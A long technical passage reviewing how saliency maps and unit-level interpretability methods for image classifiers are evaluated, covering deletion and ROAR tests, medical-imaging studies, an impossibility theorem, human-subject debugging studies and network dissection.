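*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the randomisation test as suitable for other kinds of explanation as well as saliency maps. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network receives only a photograph and the name of a class, so its masks would stay the same if the classifier were randomised after the masking network was trained. A fair test would have to retrain the masking network with the randomised classifier. Explanations from methods that use only the classifier's outputs, such as RISE and LIME, change whenever those outputs change.

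Passing offers no protection against manipulation, since nearly imperceptible changes to an image can alter its explanation.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A map that depends on the weights may still mark the wrong regions. The deletion test checks these regions. The user removes the few per cent of the photograph that the map marks as most important, runs the network, and repeats this with the next few per cent until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, the probability of the class should fall early. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important regions first, so the probability should rise early. Each test is summarised by the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of the image removed or restored.

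A made-up example with steps of 25% shows the calculation:

| Share removed or restored | Deletion, map's order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, map's order | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

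Each area is the sum of the average heights of the four steps, multiplied by 0.25. For the map's deletion curve, the average heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20 and give an area of 0.30. The map does better than the random order in both tests. Without the random order for comparison, an area of 0.30 would mean very little, because some photographs lose their class after almost any damage.

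The curves can't always distinguish between maps that disagree. For network A at (1, 0.5), replacing either patch with black lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. In the insertion test, the score stays at 0 until both patches are restored. The gradient ranks the second patch first, but the opposite ranking would produce the same curves.

### Retraining after removal, and ROAD

A low deletion area may also reflect the network's reaction to holes, which the training images didn't have. ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, avoids this by training a new network on the damaged images:

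1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the same share of the most important pixels in every image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares, and with pixels chosen at random.

Removing the input features that a good map ranks highest should reduce accuracy faster than removing features at random. According to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the main result was that several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings.

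Retraining accustoms the network to missing pixels, but it also produces a different network. If a photograph of a ski resort contains two chairlifts and the original classifier relied on one of them, correctly removing that one may not affect the new network's prediction, because it can learn to use the other. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class is left in the images. Its results can also be misleading because the positions of the removed pixels can reveal the class, as with L2X's code. ROAR also needs a separate training run for every method and every share of pixels, which is impractical for most users with a large classifier.

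ROAD (remove and debias) uses the original network without retraining it and fills the removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. Three missing pixels between values of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. This is meant to keep the altered image closer to the training data than a fixed value does, and it makes the outline of the removed area harder to detect. But interpolation, like inpainting, can restore the evidence the user meant to remove.

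### Four kinds of removal on breast MRI scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested how much faithfulness results depend on the way image patches are removed. The researchers split 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts by patient, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. A vision transformer classified each scan as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers made maps with seven methods and removed patches in steps of 5%, using a random removal order as a control.

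The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better, for the random order and three of the methods. Gradient attention rollout adds the gradients of the class score to attention rollout. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

| How patches were removed | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
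|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map improves on the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps beat the random order by 0.095. The maps and the classifier are identical in both tests, so a researcher who had used only black patches might have concluded that HiResCAM was worthless. The "black" was a value far outside the range of the scans. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan separated the methods much better.

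The leading method also changed with the type of masking. Gradient attention rollout was marginally ahead with black patches, Grad-CAM was marginally ahead with white and lowest-intensity patches, and the two tied with attention masking. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did better in the insertion test (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better), while gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions. Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages, so the study is stronger evidence for choosing either method over HiResCAM than for choosing between the two.

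Plain attention maps are the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, so a direct comparison favours Grad-CAM. As another control, the researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights and not far from the random 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over attention therefore came from its maps being specific to one class.

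The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should reflect a poor classifier as accurately as a good one. But the methods might rank differently for a better classifier or another task.

### Dense breasts and the controls in a mammography study

Many medical studies check a saliency map against the outline of a lesion instead of removing anything. This measures whether the map highlights the area where a radiologist would look, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used outlines but added controls to find out what the result meant.

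Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, so it can hide them. Jaheen compared 632 malignant images of dense breasts with 713 of non-dense breasts, from 751 patients. Three convolutional architectures, each trained five times on different subsets of patients, produced 15 classifiers. For each image, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion explained the predictions of classifiers whose training data excluded that patient.

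Grad-CAM's highest point was on or near the lesion in 44% of the images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. A second measure, the energy lift, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the average saliency inside the lesion and the average outside it. If a lesion fills 2% of the breast and receives 4% of the saliency, the ratio is about 2 and the energy lift is about 1 bit. A uniform map scores zero for a lesion of any size.

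| Method | Gap in energy lift, dense minus non-dense | Gap after adjusting for the kinds of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits |

The adjustment matters because dense breasts in this dataset had more calcifications (clusters of tiny specks), and maps for calcifications scored lower than maps for solid lumps. After the adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap, which came mostly from one of the three architectures. No gap was significant in an exploratory analysis that adjusted each method separately. Jaheen warns that the adjustment may remove some of the real effect of density, since dense tissue also influences which lesions radiologists find.

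Three controls helped to separate the image, the classifier and the saliency method:

- A simple filter that marks small bright spots, with no classifier involved, scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts. The lesions there really do stand out less, but every saliency method had a larger unadjusted gap than the filter.
- With random weights, the density gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and for integrated gradients on the one architecture tested. The gap therefore depends on what the classifiers learned.
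- Filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue lowered the malignancy score less in dense breasts, compared with filling in other regions of the same shape. The classifiers relied less on these lesions.

The last control affects how to interpret the 44%, because a map that misses the lesion may be correct if the classifier doesn't rely on the lesion. Jaheen also ran a removal test with ROAD, removing between 1% and 20% of the breast, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important. In 94% to 99% of the images, removing the most important pixels first lowered the score more. This test is easy to pass, but it shows that the maps carried some information about what the classifiers used, even where they missed the cancer. The study did not compare different ways of filling the removed pixels, so the MRI result is a reason to treat the exact sizes of these effects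 with caution.

### An impossibility theorem

Even if a map passes all of these tests, it may not show, for example, whether brightening one pixel would raise or lower the class score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, the attribution alone is not guaranteed to answer this any better than a guess.

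The theorem has conditions on the method, the baseline and the networks:

- The method is *complete*, so the attributions add up to the difference between the score and its average over the baseline. It is also *linear*, which here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the attribution of its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
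- The baseline extends beyond the small changes that the user is asking about. A black baseline does, if the question concerns slight changes to a bright pixel.
- The network could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions that behave in a chosen way near the image and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Let p be the user's chance of answering correctly for the least favourable network whose score would rise, and q the same chance for the least favourable network whose score would fall. Then p + q can't be more than 1. The user can reach 1 without the attribution by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "rise" (1 + 0), so the attribution guarantees no improvement over guessing.

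Two small networks with one pixel x show why:

Network B: f = ReLU(x)

Network C: f = 1.5 × ReLU(x) − 2.5 × ReLU(x − 0.4)

| x | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.5 (image) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Network C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the image has only one pixel, completeness fixes that pixel's attribution at f(0.5) − f(0), which is 0.5 for both networks. Yet brightening the pixel raises the score of network B and lowers that of network C. If the image has other pixels that the network ignores, linearity ensures that this pixel's attribution stays the same. The general proof extends this result to any two kinds of behaviour near the image. It works by preserving the behaviour that the user asks about and changing the function elsewhere until the attribution has the required value.

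An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous, because a score can equal its baseline value at the image and still change if the image changes slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' measured survival benefit, but the values alone don't justify that conclusion.

The plain gradient distinguishes networks B and C, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. It is reliable for this question if the change is small enough, but saturation can make it fail for larger changes.

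To test whether this worst case over all possible networks resembles the networks people train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, at predicting the direction of the resulting change in output and at identifying features that had no effect. On the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On the three image datasets, no method was clearly better than guessing. The experiments treated every pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel usually has very little influence, so the results don't show that maps are equally uninformative about a whole region such as a caption strip.

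### Asking the network directly

They advise stating the task precisely and then querying the network. To find out whether the classifier relies on the caption strip, for example, a user can vary the strip in a set of photographs and record the scores.

They also calculated how many queries such a test needs. Suppose that changing one feature by up to δ might change the output by at least ε, and that the output can't change faster than L times the feature. A test that tries n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

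1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))<sup>n</sup>

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the bracket is 0.6, so five queries detect the effect at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can vary together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 queries, because the query count grows exponentially with the number of pixels. That is a few times as many as RISE uses for one map. Varying a whole region as a unit takes far fewer queries, but the user then has to choose the region and what to put in it.

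A user who still wants a map can at least record how it was made. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, including the baseline, what replaces removed regions, the distribution of random samples and any change to the backpropagation rule.

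## Testing whether an explanation helps people find a fault

A saliency map can pass the tests in the previous section and still leave its user unaware that the classifier relies on a caption strip. Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether explanations help people find such faults. In one, they plant a fault in a network, usually by adding a misleading cue to its training images, and check whether the explanation reveals it. In the other, they show people explanations and ask them to predict the network's outputs or judge which are correct. The husky and wolf study used a planted fault but had no control group.

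### Whether maps mark a planted cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. An ideal map would mark only the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared that map with the maps from 15 methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

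All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 by a more lenient standard. This standard weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so it rewards a method for marking the same parts of the background with and without an animal. One of the two methods that had scored below 0.08 came first by this standard, with 0.98. The claim that all the methods detected the background therefore depends partly on which standard is used.

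The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. Their similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the error from the map.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a fault that links a specific trigger to a wrong answer. With one trojan, the network labelled photographs "bullfrog" 96% of the time when they had a smiley-face patch anywhere in them. The researchers ran 16 attribution tools on 100 photographs that contained a patch, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's position. They compared the tools with an edge detector.

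Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools, including LIME and the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion may be particularly good at finding a compact patch, since a sliding square can cover much of it at once.

A map can also mark a cue that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured such false alarms on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They trained the faulty networks on images in which one class had a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

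The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

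For the dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag. A user who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it and check whether the answer changes. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both the faulty and the sound networks, which fits the earlier finding that its maps partly reproduce the image. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to outline.

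### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

A developer who suspects that a network relies on the tag can look for it in the maps of tagged images, but one who doesn't may inspect only untagged images, where no map can mark the tag. To simulate the second situation, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and sound networks produced for images without the cue. When the cue was the tag in hand X-rays, the maps' similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods.

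They concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the fault. The lower figures do show that the maps differed, but a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with. Two sound networks trained separately might also produce different maps, so a difference alone does not indicate a fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

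The 2020 study also tested whether people notice such a fault. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's answers and maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for the network that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

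Participants rejected networks with other faults, such as mislabelled training data, more firmly, but mainly because the networks' answers were visibly wrong. They might have relied on the maps more in a task they knew less about. Every participant had a map, so the study could not measure the effect of the maps.

The 2022 study fixed this with a control group that saw only the network's answers. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them that the network might rely on a misleading cue and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV's concept scores and a method that shows the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations:

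| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became less confident in it but did not reject it. The influential training images lowered the rating of the sound network just as much, which suggests that they made participants more doubtful in general rather than helping them detect the fault. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. The developer also needs some idea of what to look for, because TCAV can reveal reliance on a tag only if the developer has thought to test "tag" as a concept.

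### Generating the trigger instead of finding it in an image

Feature synthesis tools generate images or patches that push the network towards a chosen answer, so they don't need an existing image that contains the cue. A person then tries to recognise what the generated images or patches have in common. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools on 12 trojans. Four were triggered by patches, four by visual styles such as wood grain, and four by ordinary objects. A fork, for example, made the network answer "cicada".

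The survey had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each of the nine tools and 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best tools, participants chose the correct trigger less than half the time on average, and none of the tools worked for style triggers. Combining all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

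Casper and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the output for the target class, and others that activate the ten units in the layer below that raised this output most when their activations were doubled. The images for the units were less helpful, which is relevant to methods that study individual units. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually represent a trigger, and that many of the units also respond to irrelevant things.

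Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution tools while using less information, but the two tests are hard to compare because they scored attribution maps by correlation with the patch and synthesis tools by people's answers. The survey also included the correct trigger in a list, which a developer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. They add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

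### Predicting what the network will answer

If an explanation teaches people the rule a network follows, they should be able to predict the network's answers to new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online, keeping 723 after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven others. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so a map that merely encoded the answer, like L2X's single pixel, would not help.

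One of the three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, and another used a classifier for two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, half the answers shown were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

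The score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group without maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
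| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, participants predicted the husky classifier's output correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 62% without maps. SmoothGrad was the only method with a statistically significant benefit in both the husky and leaf tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. The last row is a control for attention, with maps that marked visually striking areas without using the network. These maps scored low, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at.

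Maps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed to help people with the foxes because they show which regions the network used but not what it responded to there. If a map marks the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know which shape of ear leads to which answer. The marked regions also looked more alike for the two foxes than for the classes in the other two tasks, which supports this hypothesis. It is reasonable but not yet established, because there were only three tasks and they also differed in their networks and difficulty.

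### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A person can predict a network's answer without knowing whether it is correct. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell if a network's answer was correct, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be easier to explain. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions with patches from training images, called prototypes.

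In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class, with a 25% chance of guessing right. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations. For photographs of birds, the results were:

| Explanation | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the correct class when the network was right | Chose the correct class when the network was wrong |
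|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants with Grad-CAM maps believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. When the network was wrong, they identified its predicted class 53.6% of the time but found the correct class hardly more often than by guessing. The maps therefore gave them some information about which class the network had predicted but almost none about whether the prediction was correct. A faithful map of a wrong prediction should show the evidence that led to it, so this result does not necessarily indicate a defect in the maps.

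Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The studies had no group without explanations, so they show that trust was high but not that the explanations raised it. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

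The results for the prototype networks are also open to dispute. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for grouping prototypes by class and hiding their activation values, because many of these networks do not classify images that way. It also argues that detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The bird watchers who ranked sentences for Hendricks and colleagues had a similarly subjective task.

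### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten conditions. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the network was more confident.

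Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of the difficulty. Suppose overlap is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. On VGG-16's grid of 16-pixel squares, an abnormality of 10 by 10 pixels that lies within one marked square has an overlap of 100/256, or 0.39. An abnormality of 80 by 80 pixels that touches 6 by 6 marked squares has 6,400/9,216, or 0.69. The smaller abnormality gets a much lower score, even though both maps mark the best possible squares.

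As with the mammograms, agreement with an outline measures localisation, not faithfulness. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner. A faithful map of that network might mark areas far from the fracture. A map can also score well without explaining anything. Jaheen cites a finding that a map of where breast lesions typically occur, made without any classifier, can locate lesions better than the maps of trained classifiers.

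Good localisation also does not ensure that a map is useful to people. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM maps located the object and how much confidence participants had in the prediction. A hospital that wants to know whether maps help its doctors catch a classifier's mistakes would have to test the doctors on that task.

### A protocol for a small study

A small team could use the following design to test whether Grad-CAM maps help people discover, without a warning, that a classifier relies on a caption strip:

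1. Train two networks to tell ski resorts from bedrooms. For the faulty network, add a caption strip to every ski resort and to no bedroom. For the sound network, add it to half the photographs of each class.
2. Confirm the fault without using an explanation. Adding the strip to bedrooms should change the faulty network's answer to "ski resort" more than 85% of the time, and the sound network's less than 10% of the time.
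3. Assign each participant at random to one network and one of three conditions: answers alone, answers with Grad-CAM maps, or answers with maps from an edge detector.
4. Show 15 photographs in which every ski resort has a strip and no bedroom does. Choose photographs that both networks classify correctly, so that the answers don't give the fault away.
5. Remove the maps and ask participants to predict the network's answers to 12 new photographs. Use six ski resorts without a strip and six bedrooms with one, all chosen because the two networks disagree about them.
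6. Ask participants to describe what the network relied on, and only then ask how much they trust it. Have evaluators who don't know the conditions read the descriptions.

The main measure is the accuracy of the predictions in step 5, averaged over the two networks. Someone who assumes the network recognises scenes will be right every time about the sound network and wrong every time about the faulty one. Someone who always suspects the strip will have the opposite result. Either assumption averages 50%, so a higher average means the maps helped people tell the networks apart. The trust ratings need a separate analysis, since maps could raise them without improving the predictions.

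The edge detector is a demanding control because it will probably highlight the lettering on the strip. If as many people mention the strip after seeing the edge detector's output as after seeing the Grad-CAM maps, the Grad-CAM maps may only have drawn attention to a visible object.

Suppose 20% of participants would name the strip without maps and 50% would name it with them. A study with about 39 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Six groups of 40 would require 240 participants, and ten-minute sessions would cost $480 in wages at $12 an hour, the rate that Kim and colleagues paid. The same task would work for additional groups that receive sentences or concept scores instead of maps.

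A caption strip is easy to see, so the team should repeat the study with a less visible fault, such as a blurred background. It could also warn half of the participants that there may be a misleading cue, to test whether explanations help people discover a fault or only confirm a suspicion. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of faulty networks and datasets with planted cues, so that different teams could test explanations on the same faults.

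## Reading the units directly

A saliency map may mark a fox's ears without showing which shape of ear the classifier responds to. Researchers use network dissection to look for this kind of information in the network's individual units.

### How dissection labels a unit

Bau and colleagues dissected a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of scene. The procedure for each unit is:

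1. Run photographs that the network did not see in training through it, and record the unit's activation at every position. Enlarge the activation maps to the resolution of the photographs.
2. Find the threshold t<sub>u</sub> that the unit's activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all the photographs. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. Use a segmentation network to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same photographs. The concepts are objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most of the "parts" are simply the top, bottom, left or right half of an object.
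4. Compare the active region with the region of each concept, and label the unit with the concept that matches best.

The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(u, c) = P[c is present and a<sub>u</sub> > t<sub>u</sub>] / P[c is present or a<sub>u</sub> > t<sub>u</sub>]

Here a<sub>u</sub> is the activation of unit u, c is a concept, and P is the share of positions, counted over all the photographs together. The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues ignored matches below 4%.

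The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25). The network had learned to detect objects from scene labels alone.

Unit 150, for example, matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels include five aviation scenes, including "runway" and "hangar", but not airplanes. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, which was not used to train the network. They counted a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

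That is good for a single unit but far from a reliable detector. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the rule made mistakes equally often on airplanes and on other objects, about one in 85 of the ImageNet photographs it selected would show an airplane.

### Removing units

Bau and colleagues tested whether the units matter to the classifier's answers by forcing them to output zero, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. For each class, they measured the balanced accuracy of telling it from all the others. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on the training photographs, then removed sets of units and measured accuracy on the validation photographs.

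The four most important units for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed these and larger sets:

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
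| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could hardly recognise ski resorts without 20 of its 512 units, although its overall accuracy barely changed. With only those 20 left, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as before but could recognise almost nothing else. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

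Zero is one possible replacement for a unit's output, as black is for the pixels hidden in occlusion. It is a natural choice for a single unit, since ReLU units often output zero anyway. But setting 492 units to zero at once gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so the 77.7% may underestimate how much information the remaining 20 units carry.

Units important to many classes tended to match their labels more closely, as measured by IoU, than units important to one class or none. A developer looking for a fault that affects only one class may therefore find the relevant units the hardest to name.

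Bau and colleagues also used the labels to examine an adversarial attack, in which imperceptible changes to a photograph of a ski resort made the network classify it as a bedroom. The attack lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas where there were none. A saliency map could show which parts of the image seemed to support "bedroom", but not that the network had detected a nonexistent bed there.

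### Whether the overlap is too low

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present (coactivation), and removing the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the predictions (functional role). He considers the evidence for both conditions weak. He criticizes the 2017 version of dissection and a 2018 ablation study, but does not discuss the 2020 ablations.

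On coactivation, he points out that even the best example units from 2017 had an IoU of no more than 30%, and that nobody had explained why 4% should be enough to label a unit. In ResNet, the network with the most labelled units, only a small fraction of units reached 4% for any concept.

An IoU score is harder to interpret than this criticism suggests, because the active region always covers 1% of all positions. If sky filled 20% of all positions, a unit active only on sky could score at most 1/20, or 5%. For rarer concepts, a low score can still be well above chance. Suppose airplanes fill 0.5% of all positions. An IoU of 9% then means that about 12% of unit 150's active region lies on airplanes, 25 times as much as if the two were unrelated, although the other 88% lies on something else.

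Some of that 88% may come from errors by the segmentation network. Its mean IoU is only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so even a unit that marked objects exactly as people do would score far below 100% against it. Such errors can't explain the 2017 results, which used regions that people had marked.

A unit can be essential to recognizing a ski resort and still respond to many things besides snow, so the ablations do not resolve the objection about overlap.

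### Whether the units do the work of their labels

Freiesleben's other objection is that the units may not have the functional role of the concepts they match. When Zhou and colleagues removed units in their 2018 ablation study, overall accuracy changed little. Accuracy for a class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. In the 2017 ResNet, as many as 37 units had the label "airplane". Freiesleben predicts that removing all 37 would only slightly impair the network's ability to detect airplanes.

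In the 2020 ablations, removing 20 units brought accuracy on most classes close to chance, so small groups of units clearly do contribute to particular outputs. Removing only four units did much less damage, which supports the complaint that a concept is spread over several units.

But the 2020 ablations do not test Freiesleben's prediction, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on a class and looked at the labels afterwards. The results show that the unit labelled "snow" helps the network classify ski resorts, but not that it helps because it detects snow. A more direct test would be to remove every unit labelled "snow" and check whether the network does worse on snowy photographs than on other photographs of the same classes.

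Bau and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a different kind of network, a generator that produces pictures of churches. They chose the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees and set them to zero. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and the walls behind the missing trees became visible. The effect matched the units' label, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also have contributed to the trees.

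Activating units could also add objects. Turning on 20 "door" units at a position on a building usually produced a door, but doing so in the sky or on a tree almost never did. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activity of other units, and a label for one unit cannot describe that dependence.

### Missing concepts and mixed units

Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from a predefined list. If a unit responded to caption strips and the list had no such concept, the unit would get the nearest available label or none. Ablation could show that the unit was important to "ski resort", but a person would have to look at the photographs that activate it most to find out why.

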